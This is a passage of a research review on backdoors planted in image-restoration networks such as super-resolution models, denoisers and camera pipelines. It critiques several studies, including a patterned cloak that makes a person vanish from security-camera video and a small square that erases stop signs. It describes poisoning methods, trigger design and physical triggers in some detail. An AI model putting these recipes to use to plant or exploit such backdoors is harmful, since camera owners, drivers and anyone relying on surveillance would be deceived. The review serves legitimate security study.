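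Duba-Sullivan and colleagues do report the ordinary error rate. The classifier, which chose among five kinds of object, labelled 4% of planes as tractor trailers after clean super-resolution and between 68% and 82% after super-resolution by the altered networks. It still labelled at least 97% of the other objects correctly. The altered SwinIR network had a slightly higher PSNR than its clean version. The percentages for planes come from only 50 pictures, so the 4% is two pictures.

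With 20 kinds of object, the attack was much weaker. The classifier made the chosen mistake in 14% to 26% of cases, PSNR fell by about 3 to 6 dB, and the pictures had visible flaws. The attack was trained and tested against the same classifier, whereas Jiang and colleagues' attack worked on classifiers not used in its training. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say they have yet to test whether it works on other classifiers.

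### Putting the trigger in a second photograph

All of these attackers control the training. In BadRefSR, an attack by Yang and colleagues, the attacker controls only the training data. The attack targets networks that use a reference image, such as the view from a phone's second lens. The attacker puts a trigger in some of the reference images and replaces the matching targets with the same picture, which contains letters, buildings and plants, but leaves the low-resolution inputs unchanged.

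The developer's own training then produces the two conflicting losses. The attacker cannot balance them as Jiang and colleagues do, and can only choose how many pairs to poison.

Yang and colleagues tested two networks, MASA-SR and TTSR, after poisoning 20% of the training pairs. The table gives PSNR in decibels on CUFED5, a set of 126 test images with references. Without a backdoor, MASA-SR scored 25.85 dB and TTSR 25.65 dB on ordinary images. The triggered columns measure how closely the output matched the attacker's picture.

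| Trigger in the reference | MASA-SR, ordinary | MASA-SR, triggered | TTSR, ordinary | TTSR, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo filter | 25.02 | 30.76 | 23.71 | 13.06 |
| Slight warping | 24.81 | 29.96 | 23.77 | 14.80 |
| Faint reflection | 24.54 | 28.20 | 23.87 | 16.30 |
| Faint overlay | 24.74 | 27.76 | 23.09 | 13.35 |
| White square | 24.69 | 22.40 | 23.91 | 13.35 |
| Colour shift | 23.28 | 9.35 | 23.96 | 13.00 |

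With the photo filter as the trigger, MASA-SR produced a good copy of the attacker's picture. The PSNR was 30.8 dB, a typical error of about seven brightness levels. The filter did about as well on two other test sets, and it lowered the ordinary score on CUFED5 by less than 1 dB. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, however, a photo filter harmed DPIR's ordinary output more than any other trigger did, so a trigger that suits one network may be useless for another.

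None of the six triggers worked on TTSR. At a PSNR of 13 dB, the typical error is about 57 levels out of 255. An evenly grey frame would score about the same against a picture of ordinary contrast, so this score is not evidence that the network reproduced the attacker's picture. SSIM was also low for TTSR's triggered outputs, between 0.09 and 0.40 across all three test sets, compared with about 0.95 for the photo filter on MASA-SR. Three of the TTSR results have identical PSNR and SSIM despite coming from different triggers or test sets, which may be a copying error.

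Yang and colleagues' results show that several triggers worked on one of the two networks, MASA-SR. Their own conclusion is broader: most of the triggers successfully compromised the model, and the attack generally did better on MASA-SR than on TTSR. TTSR did not learn the backdoor, but it got worse at its normal task. On a test set of comic-book pages, its score fell from 35.1 dB to between 25.5 and 31.3 dB. A developer who compared it with a clean version would probably notice the loss.

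They suggest that the colour shift failed on MASA-SR because its training routine randomly changes the brightness and colour of the images. These changes teach the network to cope with variety, and they probably make a colour shift useless as a signal. If so, they blocked the attack even though they weren't meant as a defence.

TTSR's resistance is harder to explain. *RefSR-Adv* (Dai and Jiang, 2026) attacked trained, unpoisoned networks by adding faint adversarial patterns to the reference image. TTSR and MASA-SR were less affected than two newer networks, whose PSNR often fell by more than 7 dB. Dai and Jiang attribute this to TTSR and MASA-SR shrinking the reference first, which blurs away fine patterns. That does not explain why the photo filter worked on only one of them, since both shrink the reference and a filter survives shrinking.

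The test sets also make it hard to apply these results to a phone. Two of the three contain no reference images, so Yang and colleagues used each full-resolution picture as its own reference. The network therefore received the correct output as part of its input, which a second lens with a different view could not provide. Yang and colleagues also resized every image to 160 by 160 pixels.

### Hiding the change in the target image

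Anyone who looks through the training images may also notice a replacement attack made through the data, because the poisoned targets all show the same irrelevant picture. BadSR, by Guo, Wen and colleagues, tries to avoid this by changing each target only slightly.

The method compares images by their features, as LPIPS does. Guo, Wen and colleagues do not know which network the developer will train, so they feed the original target and the attacker's picture into a substitute network. They then adjust the target to move its features towards those of the attacker's picture, limiting how far the pixels can change so that the target should still look like the original photograph. They hope that a network trained on the altered target will learn some of the attacker's features along with the photograph, and will reproduce them when the trigger is present.

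On average, the altered targets had a PSNR of 28.97 dB and an SSIM of 0.69 against the originals. The targets in Jiang and colleagues' attack, which are unrelated pictures, scored 5.25 dB and 0.10. The altered targets are much closer to the originals, but an SSIM of 0.69 is low for pictures that Guo, Wen and colleagues call almost identical. One of their clean networks scored 0.83 on the same kind of photograph after enlarging it from a version with a sixteenth of the pixels. A low SSIM does not establish whether somebody checking a dataset would spot the changes.

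With 10% of the training data poisoned, BadSR's success rate was between 81% and 90% across five super-resolution networks and three test sets. It did little harm to ordinary output, lowering PSNR by less than 0.2 dB. In the network used to compare poisoning rates, success rose from 86% at 10% poisoning to 91% at 20%, then barely changed at 30%, while the quality of ordinary output kept falling.

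"Success" means something much weaker for BadSR than for the I2I attack. Guo, Wen and colleagues measured it with a classifier they trained to detect the attacker's picture in an output, which was 92.4% accurate on its own test set. They also say that BadSR cannot generate a complete copy of the attacker's picture, only an image with some of its features. BadSR is therefore not a full replacement backdoor, and its 90% success rate cannot be compared with an SSIM of 0.9991.

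This weaker goal may explain why BadSR does so little harm to ordinary photographs. The altered target is close to the original, so the two losses hardly conflict. It may also explain why the choice of trigger mattered less than in the I2I attack. With BadSR's altered targets, a plain white patch succeeded 87.4% of the time on the network EDSR, against 87.8% for BadSR's calculated trigger. The calculated trigger is better mainly because it is almost invisible and degrades ordinary output slightly less. However, each image needs its own trigger, which takes about 71 seconds to calculate on a powerful graphics card. An attacker could prepare a single file this way but could not keep up with live video.

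Guo, Wen and colleagues argue that traces of the attacker's picture are enough to mislead later software. Classifiers mislabelled 67% to 79% of triggered images after a backdoored network had enlarged them. They mislabelled 11% to 17% of untriggered images from the same networks, so the backdoor and trigger together added at least 50 percentage points. Against object detectors, the attack succeeded 62% to 70% of the time.

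The lack of a test of triggered images on a clean network matters even more here than in the I2I experiments. Guo, Wen and colleagues make the BadSR trigger by searching for the disturbance that most damages a clean super-resolution network's output. A clean network might therefore produce a bad picture from a triggered image, and the classifier might mislabel the picture for that reason. Without this test, it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the poisoned training data.

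### From image files to cameras

All four studies started from files of finished colour photographs, not RAW readings, and none passed the pictures through a real lens on the way to the network. In the attacks that used triggers, the researchers added them by editing the files. The test sets often had few images or very small ones. Jiang and colleagues tested super-resolution on Set14, which has 14 images, and Guo, Wen and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide.

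A calculated pattern would have trouble getting through a camera because it depends on small differences between neighbouring pixels. An attacker who put it in the scene would have to line it up with the sensor. The lens would blur it, the colour mosaic would sample only one colour at each pixel, and demosaicing would mix neighbouring values. Sensor noise could hide what was left. Compression is another obstacle for faint triggers. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) found that existing invisible triggers stop working after lossy compression, although it also presents new ones designed to survive. Jiang and colleagues report that their own triggers mostly withstood compression, and so do Guo, Wen and colleagues.

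An attacker could reproduce some of the cruder triggers physically by sticking a patch on a wall, putting coloured film over a lens, or placing a sheet of glass so that it reflects a chosen picture into the camera. The reflection looks the most promising for attacking a denoiser, since in DPIR it did little harm to ordinary photographs and the output still matched the attacker's target picture at 0.985. But that test used a faint digital copy of a reflection in a fixed position. A real reflection would change with the light and the angle of the glass, and the network would have to recognise it despite those changes.

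## Backdoors that erase a person or an object

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would rather remove one thing from the real scene than replace the whole picture. *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, by Zhu and colleagues, is the most thorough study of this kind of backdoor. In its scenario, a person wearing a cloak with a repeated pattern walks past a security camera, and the camera's denoising network produces a clean picture of the place with nobody in it.

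Earlier attempts hid people less convincingly. Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Hiding Behind Backdoors*, poisoned the training data of the super-resolution network EDSR so that it covered a person with noise or blur when a small patch of random pixels appeared in the corner of a photograph. The noise version worked on new photographs of people, but it hid cars and backpacks only in photographs from the training set. The poisoned data included about 121 pictures of people, 20 of cars and 9 of backpacks, so the network probably memorised the cars and backpacks instead of learning a general rule. Covering the whole scene was easier than covering one object, but in both cases a viewer would see that something was wrong.

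*Invisibility Cloak* (Minxing Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has a similar name but describes a backdoor in software that estimates people's poses. The software fails to detect the person, but the photograph doesn't change, so a guard looking at it would still see them.

Zhu and colleagues' natural-looking removal is new, but they claim too much when they write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to demonstrate the vulnerability of learned ISPs. Datta and Shadbolt had already put a backdoor in a super-resolution network, and Jiang and colleagues had put backdoors in denoisers. Zhu and colleagues cite neither paper.

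### Why erasing is harder than replacing

A removal backdoor has to make the network generate the background behind the erased person, because the person blocks the camera's view of it. The attacker can't store this background in the network's weights, as they could a replacement picture, because they don't know during training where the person will later stand.

Denoising is much easier than filling a large gap, because a noisy pixel still carries some information about its true value, and its neighbours carry more. The middle of a large gap has no nearby pixels to work from, as Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) point out in *Context Encoders*, an early study of filling such gaps with neural networks. The network has to work out from the rest of the scene what probably belongs there.

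It can do so only if its output in the gap depends on pixels far away. An output pixel's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. In *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* (2021), Suvorov and colleagues blame small receptive fields for many failures of earlier inpainting systems. In their network, LaMa, every output pixel can depend on the whole image.

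The receptive field also limits how much of a picture a small trigger can change. Suppose an input pixel affects only output pixels less than $R$ pixels away, horizontally and vertically. Zhu and colleagues show that a trigger $h$ pixels high can then change an area at most

$$h + 2(R-1)$$

pixels high. With $R=50$, a 16-pixel trigger could change an area 114 pixels high, which might cover a road sign in the distance but not a whole photograph. This fits the trouble that Jiang and colleagues had when they used a patch in the corner to replace an entire picture.

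The other difficulty is that the network isn't given the area to fill. Inpainting programs normally receive the picture and a mask, which is a second image that marks the pixels to replace. A user can make the mask by painting over the person to be removed. A camera's denoiser has no input for a mask, and this attacker cannot change the camera's code to add one. The network must therefore find the person's outline, fill the area inside it and denoise the rest of the picture in one operation.

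### Using the fabric as a mask

Zhu and colleagues solved the mask problem by making the trigger cover the thing to be erased. A cloak with a repeated pattern shows both that a person is present and where their body is, whereas a single badge on the chest could show only that they are present. Every small area of the fabric contains enough of the pattern for the network to recognise it, so the network can find the outline from local detail. Folds and noise hide or distort some repeats but leave others readable.

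The training pairs must show the person in the input but not in the target, and photographing millions of such pairs would be impractical. Zhu and colleagues instead photographed a person in the cloak a limited number of times, cut out the figure and pasted it into ordinary training images. They used the original images as targets because these showed the true background behind the figure.

Pasting creates false clues that a network could learn instead of the fabric. For example, a clean cut-out in a noisy photograph is the only thing without noise. A network might learn to erase whatever lacks noise and would then ignore a real cloak, which is as noisy as the rest of the photograph. The researchers therefore gave each cut-out the same kind of noise as its photograph.

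The attack also worked on real video, which has no pasted edges, so the network probably hadn't learned to look for the edges of the cut-out. The researchers also used trigger inversion, an optimisation that searches for a pattern that activates the backdoor. The patterns it recovered from the cloak networks resembled the fabric.

### Why a simple loss produces a blur

Finding a person's outline doesn't ensure that the area inside it can be filled convincingly. Suppose the person stands in front of a wall with wide vertical stripes, some with a brightness of 40 and others 200. The visible part of the wall doesn't show where the stripes fall behind the person, so any hidden pixel is equally likely to be 40 or 200.

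If the network fills the gap with a flat grey of 120, every pixel is wrong by 80, for a squared error of 6,400. If it draws sharp stripes instead, they line up with the real ones half the time and the error is zero. The other half of the time, every pixel is wrong by 160, for a squared error of 25,600. Stripes therefore average 12,800, twice the error of the grey patch. Training with squared error pushes the network towards the grey patch, even though it looks nothing like the wall.

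Zhu and colleagues used the absolute difference, under which grey and stripes have the same average error of 80, so the loss does not favour stripes over grey. Pathak and colleagues tried both losses for filling gaps and found no significant difference between them. They report that both often favour a blurry answer.

Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by treating the area behind the cloak separately. Write $x'$ for a training input with the pasted figure, $y$ for the clean target without it, and $m$ for a mask that is 1 on the cloak and 0 elsewhere. The ordinary loss splits into two parts:

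$$|f_\theta(x')-y| = \underbrace{m\,|f_\theta(x')-y|}_{\text{behind the cloak}} + \underbrace{(1-m)\,|f_\theta(x')-y|}_{\text{everywhere else}}$$

The mask marks where the attacker pasted the figure, so the attacker has it during training, and the trained network works without it. The second part of the loss keeps the network denoising properly, and the attacker can add other terms that apply only behind the cloak.

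One of these terms compares visual features, much as LPIPS does, and reduces the blur but still leaves visible flaws. The more important one is an adversarial loss. Here "adversarial" refers to a contest between two networks, not to adversarial examples. The second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish filled-in areas of a picture from untouched ones. The image network's loss rises whenever the discriminator identifies its fill. A grey patch on a striped wall is easy to identify, but sharp stripes look real even in the wrong place. Pathak and colleagues describe the effect as choosing one of the possible fills instead of averaging them.

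Zhu and colleagues use a discriminator that scores small patches of the picture instead of the whole frame, which suits an attack that changes only part of the picture. After training, the attacker can discard the discriminator, and only the image network goes into the camera.

### Results on eight networks

For the broadest test, the researchers photographed a person in the cloak 52 times, from different angles and at distances of 5, 10 and 15 metres. They used some of these cloaked figures for training and pasted the others into test images that were new to the networks. The table gives PSNR in decibels. The last column compares the invented fill with the true background only in the area behind the cloak.

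| Task | Network | Ordinary images, clean network | Ordinary images, backdoored network | Area behind the cloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | U-Net | 33.4 | 32.7 | 17.4 |
| Removing noise | Restormer | 33.8 | 33.4 | 18.4 |
| Removing rain | U-Net | 31.2 | 29.5 | 16.6 |
| Removing rain | Restormer | 33.3 | 33.8 | 18.1 |
| Removing haze | U-Net | 27.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| Removing haze | Restormer | 29.7 | 28.2 | 17.2 |
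| Converting RAW to colour | U-Net | 20.6 | 20.5 | 16.9 |
| Converting RAW to colour | Restormer | 20.7 | 21.0 | 17.8 |

The loss on ordinary images averaged 0.6 dB, but U-Net lost 1.7 dB at removing rain and Restormer lost 1.5 dB at removing haze. A maker might notice a loss of that size by comparing the network with a trustworthy clean version, but one who buys a finished network usually has no clean version to compare.

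The fills behind the cloak averaged 17.3 dB, a typical error of about 35 brightness levels. That would be a terrible score for a denoised photograph, but it is hard to interpret for a fill, because a convincing picture of the wrong background also scores badly. The fills scored about the same in all four tasks, although the networks' ordinary scores ranged from about 20 to 34 dB. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the missing background, which is unavailable to every network, whatever its task.

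They then compared the fills of two backdoored denoisers with the output of dedicated inpainting methods. The table includes each denoiser trained with and without the feature and adversarial losses. A lower FID is better.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | FID | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMa | 22.7 | 0.41 | 60.0 million |
| CoModGAN | 21.2 | 0.62 | 79.8 million |
| Backdoored Restormer, all losses | 21.8 | 0.67 | 6.4 million |
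| Backdoored Restormer, pixel loss only | 22.9 | 1.49 | 6.4 million |
| Backdoored U-Net, all losses | 21.2 | 1.05 | 7.8 million |
| Backdoored U-Net, pixel loss only | 21.8 | 2.44 | 7.8 million |

The extra losses lowered PSNR in both networks and cut FID by more than half. Likewise, the more realistic fill for the striped wall had the larger pixel error. An attacker cares more about realism than about pixel accuracy, so the version with the lower PSNR is more dangerous.

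Restormer's fills came close to those of CoModGAN, a network more than twelve times its size, but the comparison is not quite even. The researchers made the dedicated methods' job easier by giving them accurate masks and noise-free images. However, they drew the test images from the same collection as the backdoored networks' training images, which may have helped those networks.

### A real cloak on video

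Testing with pasted figures can't establish whether the attack still works when a person moves, so Zhu and colleagues filmed someone walking in the cloak. They kept two clips for testing, with 960 frames showing the person. They ran these clips through the backdoored denoisers and then through YOLO11X, which detects people and other objects.

Without the backdoor, the detector found the person in 95% of frames. Training the backdoor with only the pixel loss reduced detection to 0.5% for U-Net and 1.7% for Restormer. In one of the frames where the detector still found a person, it recognised the blurred shape of an upper body. With all the losses, it found nobody in any of the 960 frames.

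All 960 frames came from two clips, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a result of zero out of 960 is much weaker evidence than it would be from 960 separate walks in different places. The frames do show that the backdoor can respond to real fabric as it folds and turns, and that it works against backgrounds it was not trained on. The cloak was also filmed through a real lens, whereas Jiang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Guo, Wen and colleagues added their triggers to image files.

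The rest of the pipeline was less realistic. The researchers attacked research networks rather than a production camera. They ran these networks on recorded video and added the artificial noise used in the standard denoising benchmark, which is a simple imitation of sensor noise in the dark.

The tests on RAW images used only pasted figures. The paper reports no test in which a person wearing the cloak stood in a dark scene, a sensor recorded the scene as RAW and a backdoored network inside a camera produced the picture. Its summary says that the cloaked person appears invisible "to the video surveillance system", which goes further than these experiments. A working camera would add real noise, further processing and video compression, any of which might weaken the effect or expose the fill.

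The researchers invented a measure called the inpainting rate to find frames in which the backdoor had failed. It ignores pixels where the cloak and the background have similar colours, and counts any other pixel as a failure if the output still resembles the cloak and not the background. On average, the networks passed on more than 96% of pixels. The inpainting rate measures how reliably the cloak triggers the backdoor, but it is a poor measure of how good the fill looks, because a pixel that turned bright purple would also pass, since it would no longer resemble the cloak.

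### Whether people notice

An attack that fools a detector can still fail if a guard is watching, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether 89 volunteers could spot the people in a set of pictures. Each volunteer looked at ten grids of nine pictures and selected every picture that contained a person, as in an image CAPTCHA. Of the 90 pictures, 36 showed the result of the attack, 28 the cloaked person without the attack, 11 a person in ordinary clothes and 15 an empty scene.

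Volunteers spotted the cloaked person in 91.5% of the unattacked pictures and 26.8% of the attacked ones. Zhu and colleagues describe this as deceiving 73% of volunteers, but 73% is the share of answers that missed the person. On average, each volunteer found the person in nine or ten of the 36 attacked pictures. The distinction matters because a guard watching someone cross a yard has many chances to notice them and needs to do so only once.

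Zhu and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate in their account of the results, although the 15 empty scenes could show how often volunteers reported a person when nobody was there. The 26.8% is hard to interpret without that rate. If volunteers wrongly marked 5% of empty scenes and guessed at the same rate in attacked pictures, they really spotted the person in about 23% of those pictures. If they wrongly marked 20%, they spotted the person in only about 8%, and the attack hid the person much better than the 26.8% suggests.

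In a second test, the researchers showed the volunteers ten attacked pictures, told them that each contained an invisible person, and asked how hard that person was to find. More than 80% gave a score of at least 3 out of 5. The researchers conclude that finding the person took significant effort, but a score of 3 meant "detectable with some effort". The paper doesn't report any check of whether the volunteers had found the right spot.

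Neither test used video. U-Net and Restormer, as tested here, process one frame at a time, and the losses described above don't require the fill to match from one frame to the next. If the fill changed as the person walked, a viewer might see a patch of wall shimmer. A guard who knows the place well might also notice that something is missing. The fill can look like a plausible wall, but if the real wall has a noticeboard on it, the noticeboard will disappear whenever someone in the cloak walks past it.

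### What the backdoor leaves behind

The network erases the person wearing the cloak but often leaves their shadow on the floor or their reflection in a shiny surface. This is probably because the researchers made the training pairs by pasting figures into photographs. The pasted figures cast no shadows, so the network never learned to remove shadows. An attacker could try adding artificial shadows to the training images, but the network would then have to distinguish the wearer's shadow from every other shadow, and the cloak's pattern doesn't appear in the shadow.

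The cloak also has to cover most of the person's body, with its patterned side facing the camera. In one failure, the camera caught part of the unpatterned lining, and the network left that part in the picture. The researchers also filmed the person partly behind other objects and under different indoor lighting. They report that the attack still mostly worked, but they support this with example pictures and give no success rates. When only part of a leg was showing, the network failed to remove it.

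Other traces don't depend on image processing. The backdoor affects only one camera's pictures, so people nearby can still see the wearer's loudly patterned cloak, and any camera with a clean network still records it. If the wearer opens a door or carries away a box that the cloak doesn't cover, the recording from the backdoored camera may show the door or box moving by itself.

Someone else's clothes might also trigger the backdoor by accident. Zhu and colleagues say they used a repeated pattern partly because such fabrics are easy to obtain, so an innocent visitor might wear something similar. They don't report testing how closely a fabric must match the original to trigger the backdoor. If such visitors sometimes vanished from the picture, the camera's owner might discover the backdoor before the attacker used it.

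### Planting the backdoor through data alone

The tests so far assume an attacker who controls the training and can add a discriminator. Someone who only contributes images can't do either. If they contributed pairs with the true background as the target, the network would probably learn to produce a grey patch, as in the striped-wall example.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this by using their own network to fill in the area behind the cloak in each target. The rest of the target is the clean photograph.

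The attacker's network always gives the same fill for the same input, and the position of any stripes it draws depends on the visible surroundings. The developer's network can in principle learn to predict that position and so reach a low pixel error with sharp stripes. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

The researchers trained networks with both kinds of poisoned pair at rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and tested them on the same real video. At every rate, the networks mostly recognised the cloak and removed its colours. The rate had more effect on the quality of the fill, which improved on both PSNR and LPIPS as the rate rose. Restormer did better than U-Net throughout.

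Distilled targets produced fills with slightly lower PSNR and much better LPIPS than true backgrounds did, so the fills were again less accurate but more realistic. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, distilled targets also reduced the detector's success much further. At 1% and 2%, where the fills were imperfect, detection did not fall steadily as the poisoning rate rose. Even at 10%, distillation only partly removed the blur.

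A contributor who controls 1% of the data can teach a network to react to the cloak, but the network may leave a smear in place of the person. The smear might confuse a detector in some frames but is much less likely to fool a guard, although Zhu and colleagues do not break down their volunteer results by poisoning rate.

### A patch that erases a stop sign

Covering a stop sign with patterned fabric would attract attention, so Zhu and colleagues also built a version of the attack in which a small coloured square on the sign triggers the network to erase the whole sign. In their digital tests, the square covered 0.6% to 10% of the sign's area.

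The trigger no longer marks the outline of what the network should remove, which was the main advantage of the cloak. The network now has to recognise the sign, find its edges and connect it with the square. Because real signs differ in style and condition, the researchers trained the network on many examples from a public photograph collection. They also included signs without the square in both the input and the target, so that the network would learn to leave them alone.

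In the digital tests, the four backdoored networks removed 95.9% to 99.6% of the sign's pixels when the square was present, as measured by the inpainting rate. The detector still found more of these signs than cloaked people. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the signs vary, while the cloak is always the same object.

False activations were rare. When the sign had no square, the networks removed an average of 0.6% to 3.9% of its pixels, which could reflect slight damage to many signs or severe damage to a few. The U-Net trained with all the losses removed the most. It also reproduced untriggered signs less accurately than the others, at 25.5 dB against 29.2 dB or more. A maker who tested it on enough ordinary road scenes might notice signs with pieces missing.

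The attack was weaker when the square was far from the centre of the sign, as the limit on the receptive field would suggest. The researchers trained the networks with the square in the centre, then tested it at each point of an 11-by-11 grid on a single sign. Near the centre, both networks removed almost every pixel. In the corners, Restormer removed 60% to 80% and U-Net less than 20%. The method allows for random positions during training, which might reduce this weakness, but the researchers did not use them in these tests.

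A physical test used 20 pictures of stop signs and a separate square, all printed on ordinary paper. Placing the square by hand in three positions on or beside each sign gave 60 trials.

| Position of the square | Sign fully removed | Partly removed | Not removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the sign | 17 of 20 (85%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0 |
| Corner of the sign | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0 |
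| Outside the sign | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

With only 20 trials in each position, these percentages are rough. For the centre, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. The researchers also show successful removals of a real aluminium sign, but they don't say how many attempts they made. None of the trials involved a moving car. A moving car would record the sign at many sizes as it approached, and it would have to miss the sign in most of those frames for the attack to work.

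The square removed some or all of the sign in 12 of the 20 trials where it was outside the sign, even though the training data contained no such examples. The network had apparently learned to erase stop signs near the square, a broader rule than the researchers had taught it. This makes the attack easier, since the attacker could put the square on the pole or on a wall behind the sign. It also makes accidents more likely. Zhu and colleagues report no trials with the square on other kinds of object, so it is unclear whether the same square on the door of a parked van would erase part of the van.

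## Which stages of the pipeline are most exposed

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the cloak attack worked about equally well whether the network removed noise, rain or haze or converted RAW to colour. The type of restoration therefore seems to matter less than where the network sits in the pipeline. Its position affects who is likely to supply it, which triggers can reach it, and whether an earlier version of the picture survives. Five questions help in comparing the stages:

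1. Does the stage use outside data or weights?
2. May it invent content as part of its normal job?
3. How much of the image does it see at once?
4. Does a trigger reach it intact?
5. Does the camera keep the image from before this stage?

A stage is more exposed if it uses data or weights from outside, because an attacker can tamper with them. A network that sees a large area of the image can change a large object convincingly, and if it normally invents detail, people will excuse its mistakes. Investigators can compare the result with an earlier copy of the image, if one exists. It is hardest to tell whether a trigger will reach the stage intact, because the camera changes it on the way.

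### What a camera does to a trigger

A trigger in the scene has to pass through the lens, the sensor and every processing step before the backdoored network. Suppose a dark wall has a brightness of 10, and the trigger raises every second pixel to 12. If the ISP brightens the shadows fivefold, the difference between neighbouring pixels grows from 2 to 10. If the ISP first averages neighbouring pixels to remove grain, they all become 11 and no pattern remains.

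In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) measured how much differences between image signal processors (ISPs) matter for adversarial patterns, which are faint image changes that make even an unpoisoned classifier fail. They photographed images displayed on a monitor, added a pattern to each RAW image and sent it through four ISPs, two hardware chips and two simple software versions. The same classifier then labelled the results.

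A pattern calculated for one image signal processor (ISP), the ARM Mali-C71 chip, produced the chosen wrong label for 94% of the images from that chip. The same RAW images fooled the classifier only 34% of the time when processed by a second chip and less than 20% of the time when processed by either of two software ISPs. The researchers could also design a pattern to target a single ISP. One such pattern worked 92% of the time on the second chip, but it fooled the classifier only 4% of the time after the ARM chip and never after the software ISPs. In another test, they displayed the pattern on a monitor so that it passed through a real lens. It worked about 90% of the time with the lens it was designed for and less than 10% of the time with a different one.

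Phan and colleagues conclude that an ISP can destroy, amplify or introduce a harmful pattern. Their patterns were not backdoor triggers, but the faint triggers that Jiang and colleagues calculated also depend on exact differences between pixels, so an attacker probably has to know which camera will capture them. A supplier that trains a network for a particular camera model knows this and could run its poisoned images through the same ISP before training. A coarse trigger such as the cloak should need less preparation.

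Hidden content can also survive the ISP and appear later. Software that shrinks an image may keep only some of its pixels, so an attacker who changes just those pixels can make the shrunken image show something different. In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) apply this trick to RAW data. The ISP produces a normal-looking colour image, and the hidden picture appears only after shrinking. If the ISP's workings are secret, they train a network to imitate it and use that network to calculate the changes, as Phan and colleagues also do. The attack requires access to the RAW data, so it would suit a dishonest supplier of RAW training images better than someone standing in front of a camera.

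### Triggers that start inside the camera

An attacker can bypass the lens by adding the trigger to the electrical signal from the sensor. Researchers at Ritsumeikan University did this in *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack* (2023). They attached a device to the link that carries RAW data from the sensor to the processor. The device affects the picture only when active, by overwriting some of the data, which leaves a small mark in the top-left corner.

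The researchers trained a traffic-sign classifier on a dataset in which 5% of the images had a simulated version of this mark. The classifier was 91% accurate on ordinary images, and the attack succeeded 83% of the time. The mark survived conversion from RAW to colour and a tenfold reduction in the image's width and height. It also stayed in the same place in the image wherever the camera pointed, whereas a sticker on a road sign changes size and position as a car approaches.

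In the imagined attack, someone rents a shared car, attaches the device and activates it by radio after returning the car. An attacker with that much access could do much other damage, so this is a narrow threat. Still, because the network is already backdoored, the device only has to send a simple repeating signal, which is much easier than sending a convincing false picture in real time.

The sensor link contains no trained network, so it can't hold a backdoor, but it can deliver a trigger to every later network, starting with a RAW denoiser if the camera has one. The Ritsumeikan experiment used a classifier and no learned ISP, so it doesn't show whether a denoiser would respond to the trigger or remove it as noise.

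The camera itself can also trigger a backdoor. Every sensor has small defects, and makers demosaic, sharpen and compress images in different ways, so a photograph carries traces of the camera that took it. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, trained classifiers to give the attacker's label to any photograph from one chosen phone and correct labels to photographs from nine others. The attacker doesn't have to edit the photograph or place anything in the scene.

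Guo, Zhong and colleagues could not create the backdoor just by changing the labels on the chosen phone's photographs, because standard classifiers rely mainly on the objects in a picture and tend to miss the faint traces a phone leaves. They instead trained one network to recognise the phone, built part of it into a second network that learned the backdoor, and then trained a standard classifier to imitate the second network. An attacker must control the training to do this. In four standard designs, the attack succeeded on 91% to 99.8% of the phone's photographs of the ten kinds of object used in training. It also succeeded on about 95% or more of the phone's photographs of other objects, but there were only 150 of these.

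The ten phones were all different models, so the experiment can't show whether a trigger identifies one handset or every handset of that model. This matters to an attacker because a backdoor that responds to one handset could target its owner, while one that responds to a popular model would affect so many people that somebody would probably notice.

If a fingerprint trigger worked for a single unit, a RAW denoiser would be a good place for it, because the denoiser receives the sensor's defects before other processing hides them. The maker could test the same weights in a hundred other cameras and find nothing wrong. But Guo, Zhong and colleagues worked with finished JPEG photographs and classifiers, and a small denoiser might lack the capacity to distinguish one sensor from thousands of others.

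### Denoising and RAW conversion

A RAW denoiser is close to the sensor, so a physical trigger reaches it after little processing and before any compression. Every later ISP stage treats the denoiser's output as the original measurement. If the camera then discards the RAW data, as Zhu and colleagues assume, nobody can check what the denoiser received.

The denoiser's main weakness for an attacker is that its receptive field can be small, especially if the camera chip processes the frame in strips to save memory. Suppose the field extends 50 pixels in each direction and a person in the patterned cloak is 300 pixels wide. The network could detect the fabric anywhere on the body, but in the middle of the figure its input would contain only fabric, with no background to extend into the gap. It might produce a smear that hides the person from a detector, but probably not a convincing wall. A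 maker could therefore limit removal backdoors by choosing a network with a small receptive field, though this would somewhat reduce picture quality. The smaller field would do little to protect distant people, who are small enough in the frame for it to include the background around them.

An end-to-end network that converts RAW readings into a colour picture is more exposed. It usually has to use a large area of the image at once, because the right white balance and brightness depend on the whole scene. It also replaces the conventional steps that might have produced a second colour version for comparison.

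Picture-quality tests are also less sensitive at this stage. The PSNR scores of Zhu and colleagues' clean U-Net correspond to a typical error of about 5 brightness levels when removing noise and about 24 when converting RAW to colour. Much of the larger error probably comes from differences between the two cameras that took the training pairs, such as colour and alignment. A maker who expects errors of 24 levels still has less reason to investigate an odd patch than one who expects errors of 5.

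At both stages, a large maker that photographs its own training pairs is safer than a small one that buys a finished network.

### Zoom

Buyers expect invented detail from zoom, at least at long range, but not from denoising. When the Pixel's zoom model gave a passenger jet the wrong wings, a reviewer reported it as a product flaw and had no reason to suspect an attack. A replacement backdoor that changed a distant logo or number plate might also be mistaken for a product flaw.

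Long zoom makes physical triggers harder to use. Suppose a phone with a 5x lens and a sensor 4,000 pixels wide zooms to 100x. The remaining 20x is digital, so the picture is made from a crop only 200 sensor pixels wide. A patch that fills a twentieth of the picture's width covers just ten of those pixels. At that resolution, the camera could still capture a patch of plain colour but not a fine pattern.

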